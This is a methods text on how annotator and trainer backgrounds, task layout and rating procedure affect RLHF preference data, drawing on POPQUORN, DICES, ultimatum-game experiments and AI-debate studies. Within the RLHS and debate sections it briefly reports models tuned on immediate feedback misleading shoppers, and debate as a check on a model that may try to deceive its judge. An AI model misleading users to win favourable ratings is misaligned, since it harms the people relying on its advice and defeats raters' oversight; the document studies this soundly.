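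The gap may also differ from item to item, since people who disagree about a joke on immigration may agree about a recipe. To allow for this, the researcher can replace $\beta$ with $\beta + b_j$, where $b_j$ is another random term. If the gap varies a lot, recruiting more trainers soon stops helping, and the study needs more items. For preference pairs, the item is the pair and the outcome is the choice. "Answer A" is an arbitrary label, so the researcher has to record the choice by a meaningful property, such as whether the trainer picked the warmer answer.

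### Ordered scales and odds ratios

Many rating scales have an order but no natural numbers, for example "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". The version of the model for such scales predicts the probability of choosing a category above $k$:

$$P(y_{ij} > k) = \sigma(\beta G_i + u_i + v_j - c_k)$$

$\sigma$ is again the logistic function, and $c_k$ is the cut-off between category $k$ and the next one up. The model estimates the cut-offs from the data, so "unsure" doesn't have to be halfway between the other two categories. It assumes that the same $\beta$ applies at every cut-off, which fails if, for example, one group avoids both ends of the scale.

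$e^{\beta}$ is an odds ratio, and people often misread it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user tells a chatbot that they are off to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully encourages them. Among White American raters, 9 of 25 (36%) rated the reply unsafe, compared with 16 of 23 Black American raters (70%), a gap of 34 percentage points. The odds of "unsafe" are 9 to 16 for White raters, or 0.56, and 16 to 7 for Black raters, or 2.29. The odds ratio is therefore 4.1, although Black raters chose "unsafe" only 1.9 times as often.

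The same odds ratio can correspond to very different gaps. This is what an odds ratio of 2 means at three starting points:

| "Unsafe" in the reference group | "Unsafe" in the other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |

In a mixed model, the odds ratio also compares two people who are equally strict relative to their own groups and judge the same item. It is further from 1 than the odds ratio computed from the groups' overall percentages. For example, if the combined variation among trainers and items has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of 2 in the model corresponds to about 1.6 in the percentages. It is safest to report predicted percentages for each group beside the odds ratio.

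Homan and colleagues write that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate conversations as unsafe. This wording is misleading because 53.5% is the reduction in odds, corresponding to an odds ratio of 0.465. If White men rated 12% of conversations as unsafe, that ratio would give 6% for East Asian women, or half as many. If White men rated 50% as unsafe, it would give 32%, or about a third fewer. Homan and colleagues also describe their model as a probit, which uses the normal curve in place of $\sigma$. Probit coefficients don't convert into odds ratios this way, so the reported figures are a better guide to the direction of the differences than to their size.

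### A clear gap and a poor prediction

In an invented example, two equally large groups rate answers from 1 to 5, and their averages differ by 0.2 points. Each group's average is then 0.1 from the overall average, so group membership contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the variance of the ratings.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.30 |
| Group | 0.01 |
| Individual within group | 0.19 |
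| Residual | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.00 |

With 200 people in each group and the same 50 items for everyone, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(0.19 + 0.50/50)}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

The gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100,000 studies. If the analysis left out the random term for person, the gap would be 17 standard errors.

Yet the gap is little help in predicting any one person's ratings. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one from the higher-rating group is the more generous rater 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When we predict a single rating of a familiar item, the typical error is 0.84 points if we know nothing about the rater, 0.83 if we know their group, and 0.71 if we know their individual rating habits.

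Real data look similar to the example. Wang and colleagues estimate that no single demographic characteristic explained more than 1.7% of the variation in ratings of the same item in DICES or 2.6% in POPQUORN (both described below), compared with 1.4% in the example. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

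Small gaps between groups can still matter for training, because differences between individuals largely average out when a developer pools ratings. In the example, 100 people from one group average 0.2 points higher than 100 from the other, while chance differences in who signed up move each average by only about 0.04.

Inferring something about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. The simplest form is expecting a particular Black trainer to rate 0.2 points higher because Black trainers do so on average. In a less obvious form, even the direction of the difference can be wrong. For example, graduates in region A might give emails an average politeness score of 3.0 and non-graduates 3.1, while in region B the figures are 3.4 and 3.5. If graduates make up 20% of region A and 60% of region B, the regional averages are 3.08 and 3.44. The region with more graduates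 has the higher average, and only data on individuals can reveal that graduates give lower scores than non-graduates in both regions.

### POPQUORN: four tasks and an American sample

Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, one of the broadest datasets on the question, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* They recruited 1,484 people through Prolific in samples matched to the US population on sex, age and race. Of these, 262 rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, 506 rated the politeness of work emails, 459 answered reading-comprehension questions by highlighting words in a passage, and 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite. The raters each judged 50 texts on a scale from 1 to 5 and reported their demographics afterwards.

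The table gives some of the estimated gaps. The reading score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the highlighted words overlap with the official answer.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black and Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| White and Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
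| College degree and high school | −0.02 | −0.15 | +0.03 |

Most of the gaps are a fifth of a point or less, and they change with the task. Education made no clear difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with degrees rated the same emails as less polite. Older raters found comments more offensive but emails more polite, so they weren't consistently stricter. Pei and Jurgens oversampled borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most, so a typical set of comments might show smaller gaps.

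The reading task shows that background can affect raters' competence as well as their taste. Pei and Jurgens link its racial gaps to known inequalities in schooling and economic opportunity. But the official answers are imperfect. In 50 cases where the raters' answer didn't fully match the official one, the researchers judged the official answer correct only 12 times. They report no comparable regression for the rewriting task.

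The model has a random term for item but none for person, so its standard errors for these gaps are almost certainly too small. If lasting differences between people make up 20% of the variation left after accounting for the item (an illustrative figure), then with 50 ratings per person the true standard errors are larger than the reported ones by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 49 \times 0.2}$, or about 3.3. The gap in politeness ratings between college graduates and people with a high school education would still be 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the gap in offensiveness ratings between Black and Asian raters would fall from 4.1 standard errors to 1.3. The gap of 0.29 between Black and White raters would probably be more certain than the one between Black and Asian raters, since a sample matched to the US population has few Asian members.

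Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with scores that earlier workers had given the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier workers were mostly White, but the gap could also arise because the White averages included more ratings. Each comment had an average of 8.7 ratings. In a sample that mirrors the population, about six of those would come from White raters and one from a Black rater, and an average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating. With the agreement among raters that the paper reports (0.29), this difference alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42. A fair comparison would average the same number of ratings from each group.

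### DICES: how safe is this conversation?

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers chatbot conversations, which are closer to what trainers judge. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and raters judged its last reply. In the more balanced of the dataset's two parts, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, so topic cannot explain any differences in their ratings. The researchers planned to recruit equal numbers from 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups.

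The researchers removed 19 people for careless work, which left 104 raters. We can work out from their tables that they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. This changed which men the analysis represented, even if everyone removed had been careless. The researchers counted giving every conversation the same label as a sign of carelessness, but some people may sincerely have thought that all 350 replies were harmless.

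Each rater answered 16 questions about a reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation and other topics. A single "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe for that rater. This rule magnifies small differences in strictness. A rater who answers "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently of the other questions, would call 28% of conversations unsafe, while one who does so 4% of the time would call 48% unsafe.

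About 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The raters' majority verdict differed from the verdict of the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of those, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Part of that gap comes from majority voting, under which a reply that 45% of people find unsafe counts as safe. But the experts also wrote the rating guidelines, so expertise and employment may have influenced the verdicts more than demographics did.

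Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, and looked for intersecting effects, where a combination such as being a South Asian woman affects ratings more than race and gender would separately. In the model, this means adding a term for the product of two group variables. They found no clear differences by race or gender alone after holding other characteristics constant. But South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

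A model with only the random terms for rater and conversation accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the batch of data raised that to 60%. Models with intersecting effects predicted ratings about as well as models without them. These results are expected from the variance split, because demographics can account for some of the differences between people that the random terms had already captured, but add little overall.

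The intersecting effects also rest on small groups, with only 10 Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters without a college education had 3.12 times White raters' odds of calling content unsafe, a figure they call staggering. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference. There is firmer evidence that Indigenous raters responded more strongly to the severity of the content. Their predicted chance of giving an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by 11 points. Homan and colleagues are inconsistent about age. They report in one passage that older people gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in another that younger people were more likely to choose "unsafe".

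### Knowing the group and knowing the person

Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether a language model could learn the link between demographics and ratings. Their 147,297 ratings cover five tasks: judging the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations. The data for the last three tasks come from POPQUORN and DICES. They tuned Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. The tuned model had the same architecture as many reward models.

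The model received one of four inputs: the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or the text with both. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds. They scored the predictions with a measure that gives each rating category equal weight, so a model could not score well by always predicting the most common rating.

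When the test used new texts but raters the model had seen before, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the raters' ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers did not improve the predictions further. For raters the model had never seen, adding demographics to the text barely improved the predictions.

This pattern would be puzzling if the model had learned how groups such as older women rate. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was instead using demographics to recognise individual raters. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The researchers compared raters with unique combinations of characteristics to raters with common ones. Demographics helped the model a great deal with the unique profiles but made no consistent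 difference for the common ones.

The identifying number helped most on texts that divided people, where the model's predicted spread of ratings came closer to the real one. So individual differences are at least partly learnable habits, not just noise. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the same on a small scale in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. They trained a classifier to identify which of four people had written a judgement about a pair of sentences and the explanation that went with it. It was right 57% of the time from a single judgement and 96% of the time from an average of 50. The explanations reveal writing style as well as opinion, and four people can't show anything about background, but both studies support separating individual differences from the residual when splitting the variance.

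The failure of Orlikowski and colleagues' model is compatible with the gaps between groups that Pei and Jurgens found in some of the same data. In the invented example, even knowing a 0.2-point gap exactly reduced the error in predicting one rating by less than 1%, and the model had to learn such gaps from a few hundred raters in most tasks. The failure does show that a developer who wants to predict what a particular trainer will prefer should collect more of that trainer's judgements rather than more demographic details. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse. The reason for the conflict is unclear.

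### Where the gaps are largest

Some comparisons find little or no difference. Laura Biester and colleagues (2022) looked for effects of gender across several language tasks and found no relevant association, according to Orlikowski and colleagues. In POPQUORN, the gaps between women and men were also tiny. Studies may miss gender effects if the content being rated has nothing to do with gender.

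Gaps seem to be largest when the content concerns the rater's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example of LGBTQ people judging homophobic comments, from a 2022 study by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues. The lynching conversation fits this pattern, but Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and a gap that large between groups of 25 and 23 people would arise by chance in roughly 2% of conversations, or about seven of the 350. The gap is still convincing because the subject is obviously connected to the history of Black Americans. Such a case is much stronger if the researcher predicts which items will show a gap before looking at the ratings.

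Raters of different backgrounds are also likely to differ on contested items. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) randomly split a hate-speech dataset of 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters into training and test sets 1,400 times, always testing on new comments and new raters. For each split, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text with demographics. Demographics helped more when raters agreed about the training comments (a correlation of −0.32 between disagreement and benefit) and disagreed about the test comments (0.26). Cai and Zafarani argue that group patterns are easier to learn from clear training examples, and that demographics add no useful information when the test examples are clear.

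The link with disagreement in the test set disappeared when Cai and Zafarani removed every "unclear" rating, leaving only "hateful" and "not hateful". In this dataset, then, people differed largely in what they were unsure about. That is a reason to offer trainers a middle option and keep those ratings in the analysis.

They also shuffled the demographic profiles among raters to check that the benefit was real. In the most favourable setting, a classifier given only the text scored 64.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding shuffled profiles gave 64.5, and adding real ones gave 66.0. This 1.3-point gain over text alone is modest and came under selected conditions. In two less favourable settings, real profiles changed the score by 0.01. The 1,400 divisions all draw on the same comments and people, so they are not 1,400 independent experiments.

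### Recruiting by group or by attitude

If a researcher can afford a few hundred trainers and wants to find out whether background affects ratings at all, recruiting people with different views is usually more likely to reveal an effect than recruiting from different demographic groups. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work on sexist language in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics, and the research on toxic language described earlier found the same. The American part of Community Alignment also showed that balancing a pool on demographics does not balance it on views.

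Comparing people at the two ends of an attitude scale can take far fewer participants than comparing demographic groups. Suppose, for illustration, that a scale correlates at 0.40 with how strictly people rate. People in the top and bottom quarters of the scale then differ in strictness by about one standard deviation, and 15 from each end give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Finding them would mean screening about 60 people. Detecting a gap of a third of a standard deviation, like the one between women and men in the work on toxic language, takes about 140 people in each group. However, comparing the extremes exaggerates the gap between ordinary people whose views differ slightly.

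Attitudes predict ratings well mainly when the survey questions closely match the items being rated, so each topic needs a new questionnaire, whereas a vendor can recruit by age or race without one. Applicants can also learn which opinions get them hired.

Demographic groups may also deserve to be heard whether or not group membership predicts ratings. If a chatbot makes light of lynching, there is a good case for asking Black people what they think of the reply, even if a scale of racial attitudes would explain more of the variation in ratings. Attitude scales also cover only the experiences researchers thought to ask about. Homan and colleagues describe a study of 17,280 raters by Deepak Kumar and colleagues (2021), in which people who often saw others being targeted online were, surprisingly, less likely to call a post toxic.

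For content about a particular group, it makes sense to recruit many members of that group, more than the 10 Indigenous raters in DICES. For contested topics that don't concern any one group, recruiting by attitude works better. A general study can set demographic quotas, measure one or two attitudes in an earlier session, and then admit people so that each group contains a range of views. This can require many trainers. Dividing each of the 12 groups planned for DICES into three levels of one attitude would make 36 cells, and 20 people per cell would require 720 trainers.

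## Randomising the procedure and testing whether background changes its effect

The gap between two groups' ratings can depend on how researchers collect the ratings. Doctors and laypeople might disagree about medical answers when they follow their own judgement, but agree when they follow the same guideline. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be doctors, but they can randomly choose which doctors and laypeople receive the guideline, then compare its effect on the two groups.

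The researcher asks trainers about their background before showing anyone the guideline, because the guideline could influence their answers. The researcher then randomises doctors and laypeople separately, so that the same share of each group receives the guideline.

### Four numbers from one regression

The simplest analysis fits one equation to everybody's ratings:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + \beta_2 G_i + \beta_3\, T_i G_i + \varepsilon_i$$

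- $Y_i$ is the percentage of pairs in which trainer $i$ picks the more accurate of two medical answers.
- $T_i$ is 1 if the trainer received the guideline and 0 if not.
- $G_i$ is 1 if the trainer is a doctor and 0 if not.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that makes trainers differ.

Suppose the averages come out as follows (all numbers invented):

| | No guideline | Guideline | Effect of guideline |
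|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Doctors | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 10 points | −10 points |

$\beta_0$ is 50, the average for laypeople without the guideline. $\beta_1$ is 15, the effect of the guideline on laypeople. $\beta_2$ is 20, the gap between doctors and laypeople when neither has the guideline. $\beta_3$, the interaction, is −10. The guideline's effect is 10 points smaller for doctors than for laypeople, so it narrows the gap by 10 points.

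$\beta_1$ is the guideline's effect for laypeople, though people often misread it as the overall effect. In a pool that is half doctors, the overall effect is 10 points, whereas $\beta_1$ is 15. If a researcher instead codes laypeople as −½ and doctors as +½, $\beta_1$ becomes the overall effect of 10, and $\beta_3$ stays at −10. If each trainer judges many pairs, the equation also needs the random terms for trainer and item described earlier.

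The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose doctors had instead gone from 90% to 95%. The guideline would still have a larger effect on laypeople in percentage points (15 against 5), but it would have a larger effect on doctors in odds (an odds ratio of 2.1 against 1.9). Percentage points are usually the better choice for a study of trainers, because a pool's overall share is the average of its groups' shares, weighted by size.

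As with gaps between groups, it is best to choose the trait of interest in advance. The study also needs a large sample, because detecting an interaction requires far more people than detecting an overall effect.

Because the guideline was assigned at random, the 15 points and the 5 points are both causal effects. The difference between them shows which group the guideline helps more, but not why. Doctors may gain less because they already know the medicine, because they are older, or because they ignore guidelines from people who aren't doctors. A real example is *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, which had 600 people in Japan play economic games with either a human or an AI agent and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.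 That could reflect culture, or anything else that differs between the countries or between the dates of the two studies.

### Telling people that their choices will train an AI

Most studies of trainers tell participants that an AI will learn from their choices, but researchers rarely think of this notice as a treatment. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments that tested its effect. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis).

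All five experiments used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should therefore accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total. Treiman and colleagues told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals, and said nothing about training to the others. In all five, the people who thought they were training an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit.

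*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments with the same game. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half labelled as coming from another person and half from an AI. Participants with the notice also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round.

In the first experiment, 110 people got the notice and 103 did not. Those with the notice rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The difference on unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations, which we calculated from the test statistics. Self-interest could explain this difference, because participants expected to play against the AI they had trained when they returned for a later session with higher stakes.

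The second experiment therefore added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Each extra dollar on offer multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 7.6 in the control group and by about 12 among people training an AI for others. This is also an interaction, but it is between the notice and the size of the offer rather than the person's background.

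The money at stake was small. In the 2023 experiments, participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $3 offer in that round cost them 15 cents, not the "few bucks" mentioned in the university's account. If the six amounts came up equally often, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up an average of 5 cents out of an expected 17.5 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less willing to teach fairness when it costs them real money.

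The webcam is a more serious problem. Control participants saw no picture of one, so the notice group differed from them both in knowing about the training and in being repeatedly reminded that something was watching. People may behave more virtuously when they feel observed. Showing both groups the picture, with a caption about quality control for the control group, would separate the two explanations.

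The change also lasted. Government Technology reports that participants came back two or three days after a session of about five minutes and played the same way, although the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, but participants may also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent.

### Intuition or deliberation

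The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool told the university that people may not have been thinking about future consequences. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) followed this up with three experiments in which the AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them. Participants or other people would make proposals to that AI in a later session. The profitable plan was therefore to accept every offer, which earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Participants who saw the notice still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation.

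This rules out careful pursuit of money better than it rules out careful thought. Someone could think carefully, decide that fairness is worth a few cents, and reject the same offers. A stronger test would measure thinking style beforehand and check whether the notice's effect depends on it. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* links acceptance of low offers to the kind of thinking that the bat-and-ball question measures. If the notice works through quick intuition, it should change high scorers' choices less than low scorers'. The analyses in the 2023 paper covered the notice, the partner and the offer, but no participant traits, so they can't show whether the notice affects some kinds of people more than others.

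### What the notice means for studies of trainers

People may give different ratings when they know they are training a model than when they are answering an ordinary survey. The informed ratings are the right ones for conclusions about commercial training, because paid trainers know what their work is for. It is riskier to tune a model on ratings people gave for another purpose and treat the result as what those people would have taught it.

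The notice could also change the gap between groups. Nearly everyone agrees that $1 out of $10 is a mean offer, so the notice pushed participants in the same direction, but liberal and conservative trainers may want to teach a model opposite lessons about abortion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of liberals and 45% of conservatives prefer a particular answer about abortion in an ordinary survey, and that the notice raises the liberal figure by 10 points and lowers the conservative figure by 5. The gap would double from 15 points to 30, and a researcher who relied on the survey would underestimate how differently the two groups would train a model.

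Trainers have to consent to training a real model, so a researcher can't withhold the notice but can randomise how prominent the reminder is during the task. The persistence result is also a reason to use different people in each condition, because people who start with the reminder may still be affected by it in the second half. Asking recruits whether they have worked as trainers before is worthwhile for the same reason.

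### Changing the layout of the task

Procedures can also matter when they contain no message. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a labelling task. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and differed only in how the questions were arranged. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received three judgements per version.

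| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

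Annotators who saw both questions on one screen used both labels least often. Kern and colleagues suspect this version is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Kern and colleagues report a t-value of 5.93 for the difference in hate speech labels between versions B and C, but the percentages differ by only 1.4 points. Treating all 18,000 or so labels as independent would give a t-value of about 2.1, and allowing for repeated judgements by the same people should usually reduce it further. The 6.7-point difference between versions A and D is much less likely to be due to chance. If, for illustration, lasting differences between annotators made up 10% of the variation, this difference would still be about four standard errors.

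The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on each version's labels, repeating the training with ten random seeds. On tweets from all five versions, the classifier trained on version A detected offensive language slightly worse than the others, with a balanced accuracy of 0.772 compared with 0.792 to 0.802 (0.5 is chance). Classifiers didn't do better on test labels from their own version than on labels from other versions, which suggests that they didn't simply learn a standard specific to their version.

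Agreement between the classifiers is more informative. Kern and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On offensive language, the classifiers from versions B to E agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the classifier from version A at only 0.68 to 0.75. Layout probably explains most of this drop, because the scores among B to E already reflect the disagreement that comes from training on different people's labels. A proper comparison would still need to measure that disagreement between classifiers from the same version.

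The same pattern was weaker in the labels, where agreement was about 0.70 to 0.74 among versions B to E and 0.63 to 0.66 between those versions and version A. Training seems to have removed much of the random disagreement while keeping the consistent difference. For hate speech, the labels from version E agreed least with the others (0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 among versions A to D), but the classifier trained on them did not differ noticeably from the other classifiers. A difference in labels therefore doesn't always produce an equally visible difference between models.

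In a study of trainers' backgrounds, an effect of layout can be mistaken for a difference between groups. If younger trainers mostly work on phones that show one question at a time, and older ones on computers that show everything at once, the layouts alone could produce an age gap. Researchers should give everyone the same layout or assign layouts at random within each group. Kern and colleagues published their annotators' demographics with the labels, so anyone can test whether layout affected some groups more than others.

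### Rating an answer before and after its consequences

A trainer usually judges advice before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards models for raising false hopes. For example, a shopper who asks for an 8K television will be pleased to hear that one is in stock, but annoyed to discover at home that it isn't 8K. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for their rating.

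The researchers tuned one version of a Llama model on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, the feedback came from a larger language model rather than people. They then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to shop with one of the two models. Participants asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

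| | Model tuned on immediate feedback | Model tuned on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Usefulness is −1 if a person buys a product that fails the requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy a suitable product at the lowest price. People who gave their ratings immediately saw no difference between a model that misled them and one that mostly didn't.

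The experiment randomised which model each person met, but everyone rated twice in the same order. Ratings of the hindsight model hardly changed between the two occasions, so the order alone probably didn't cause the other model's ratings to fall by 1.09 points. But the experiment can't show that real people's hindsight ratings would train a better model, because neither model was trained on people's ratings.

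Liang and colleagues did not compare groups of participants, but seeing the outcome should change trainers' ratings less if they can already foresee the consequences of the advice. Doctors might notice a dangerous suggestion in a medical answer at once, while laypeople would notice it only after reading what happened to the patient. Expertise would have helped less in the shopping task, because only the chatbot had the product details.

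### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full design, with two procedures and two groups chosen for their beliefs. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 68 Americans as judges, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The correct answers came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

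In one procedure, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the other, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time. Judges gave a verdict before and after the debate or consultancy. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

| | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
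| Mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. The first difference is statistically significant ($p < 0.01$) and the second isn't ($p = 0.2$). Showing that belief changes the effect of debate requires a test of the difference between the two effects. Rahman and colleagues' test gave an interaction odds ratio of 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74 ($p = 0.13$), so debate may help mainstream judges much more than sceptics, or slightly less. The evidence that debate equalises the two groups is therefore weak, though Rahman and colleagues lean towards that interpretation.

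The comparison itself is also open to doubt, because Rahman and colleagues do not mention random assignment when describing the design and the two procedures seem to have had slightly different judges. The average number of sessions per judge implies that nearly all 68 judges worked with a single adviser but only about 51 took part in debates.

Their figures also make it possible to separate the sessions in which the single adviser was right from those in which it was wrong:

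| Final accuracy with a single adviser | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 86% | 82% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 29% | 47% |

Most of the difference between the groups comes from the sessions with bad advice. Mainstream judges more often give up a correct verdict when the adviser argues against it. They may trust AI systems more, or trust anyone who cites scientific papers, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

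The table also shows how much the result depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. If the adviser were right in 80% of sessions and judges reacted to each argument as before, both groups would reach about 75%, so the difference between them would vanish and the single adviser would beat debate. Models that people use as advisers are often right more than half the time, although the experiment was meant to study a model that might be trying to deceive its judge. An interaction between belief and procedure can therefore appear or disappear because of a detail of the procedure unrelated to belief.

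### Selecting good judges and teaching people to judge

Irving and Askell hoped researchers would find people who judge AI debates unusually well, or teach others to do so. In the COVID-19 study, judges whose general beliefs matched the scientific consensus were only 2 to 4 points more accurate about specific claims than sceptics were before hearing any argument. Selecting judges by their general views would therefore have achieved little.

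Selecting people by a test is more promising, but the test has to be long. Suppose judges' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a test of 20 claims, luck adds a standard deviation of about 10 points. The top quarter of judges would score about 14 points above average on the test, but only about 3 points above average on new claims. On a test of 100 claims, the top quarter would score about 9 points above average, and nearly 5 points above average on new claims. The judges in the COVID-19 study each took part in too few sessions to show which of them were good at judging.

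Procedure can partly substitute for selection. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which debate helped non-experts reach up to 88% accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions. Those questions were about a text, not a political controversy, so the figure isn't comparable with the 70% for COVID-19 claims. But the result does show that laypeople can judge some difficult material well when the arguments help them find the evidence.

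To find out whether judging can be taught, a researcher should assign people to a course at random, because volunteers are probably keener already. The final test should use new items in a format the course didn't practise, and participants should judge them without help. Field experiments on lung cancer diagnosis have found that AI input during training and earlier practice can improve the diagnoses people later make without AI. AI trainers rarely get feedback as clear as a biopsy result, since there is often no test to show whether they chose the better answer.

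There is less evidence on experts as trainers of chatbots. *Feedback Forensics* compared experts with other raters but did not establish whether the experts judged better or just less consistently. Confusing the two explanations could be expensive because specialists charge high fees.

An experiment could test whether lack of knowledge explains the gap between doctors' and laypeople's choices. Both groups would judge the same pairs of medical answers twice, several weeks apart, to measure consistency, and half of each group would receive a fact sheet with the relevant medicine. If lack of knowledge explains the gap, the fact sheet should move laypeople's choices towards those of doctors and barely change the doctors' own. If it changes neither group, then either knowledge isn't the reason, or a page of facts can't replace years of practice. This interaction between fact sheet and background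 is a little more informative than usual about why the groups differ, because the fact sheet supplies one specific thing that doctors have and laypeople lack.

A study of trainers' backgrounds needs answers from the model whose accuracy someone has checked. A doctor may know better than a patient whether a dose is safe, but has no special authority on whether the answer should sound warm. Researchers should therefore score accuracy and style separately. Otherwise, "expert" ratings may reflect doctors' taste in prose as well as their knowledge of medicine.

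### Tired and distressed trainers

A trainer's judgments may also change during the day, for example after six hours of reading about violence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that such changes could affect trained models. They define a rater's state as the person's current mood, attention and ability to regulate emotions, as opposed to lasting traits such as politics. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results.

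They extend the Bradley–Terry formula by letting the score of an answer depend on the state $s$ of the person judging it. The data then record an average over the states in which people worked:

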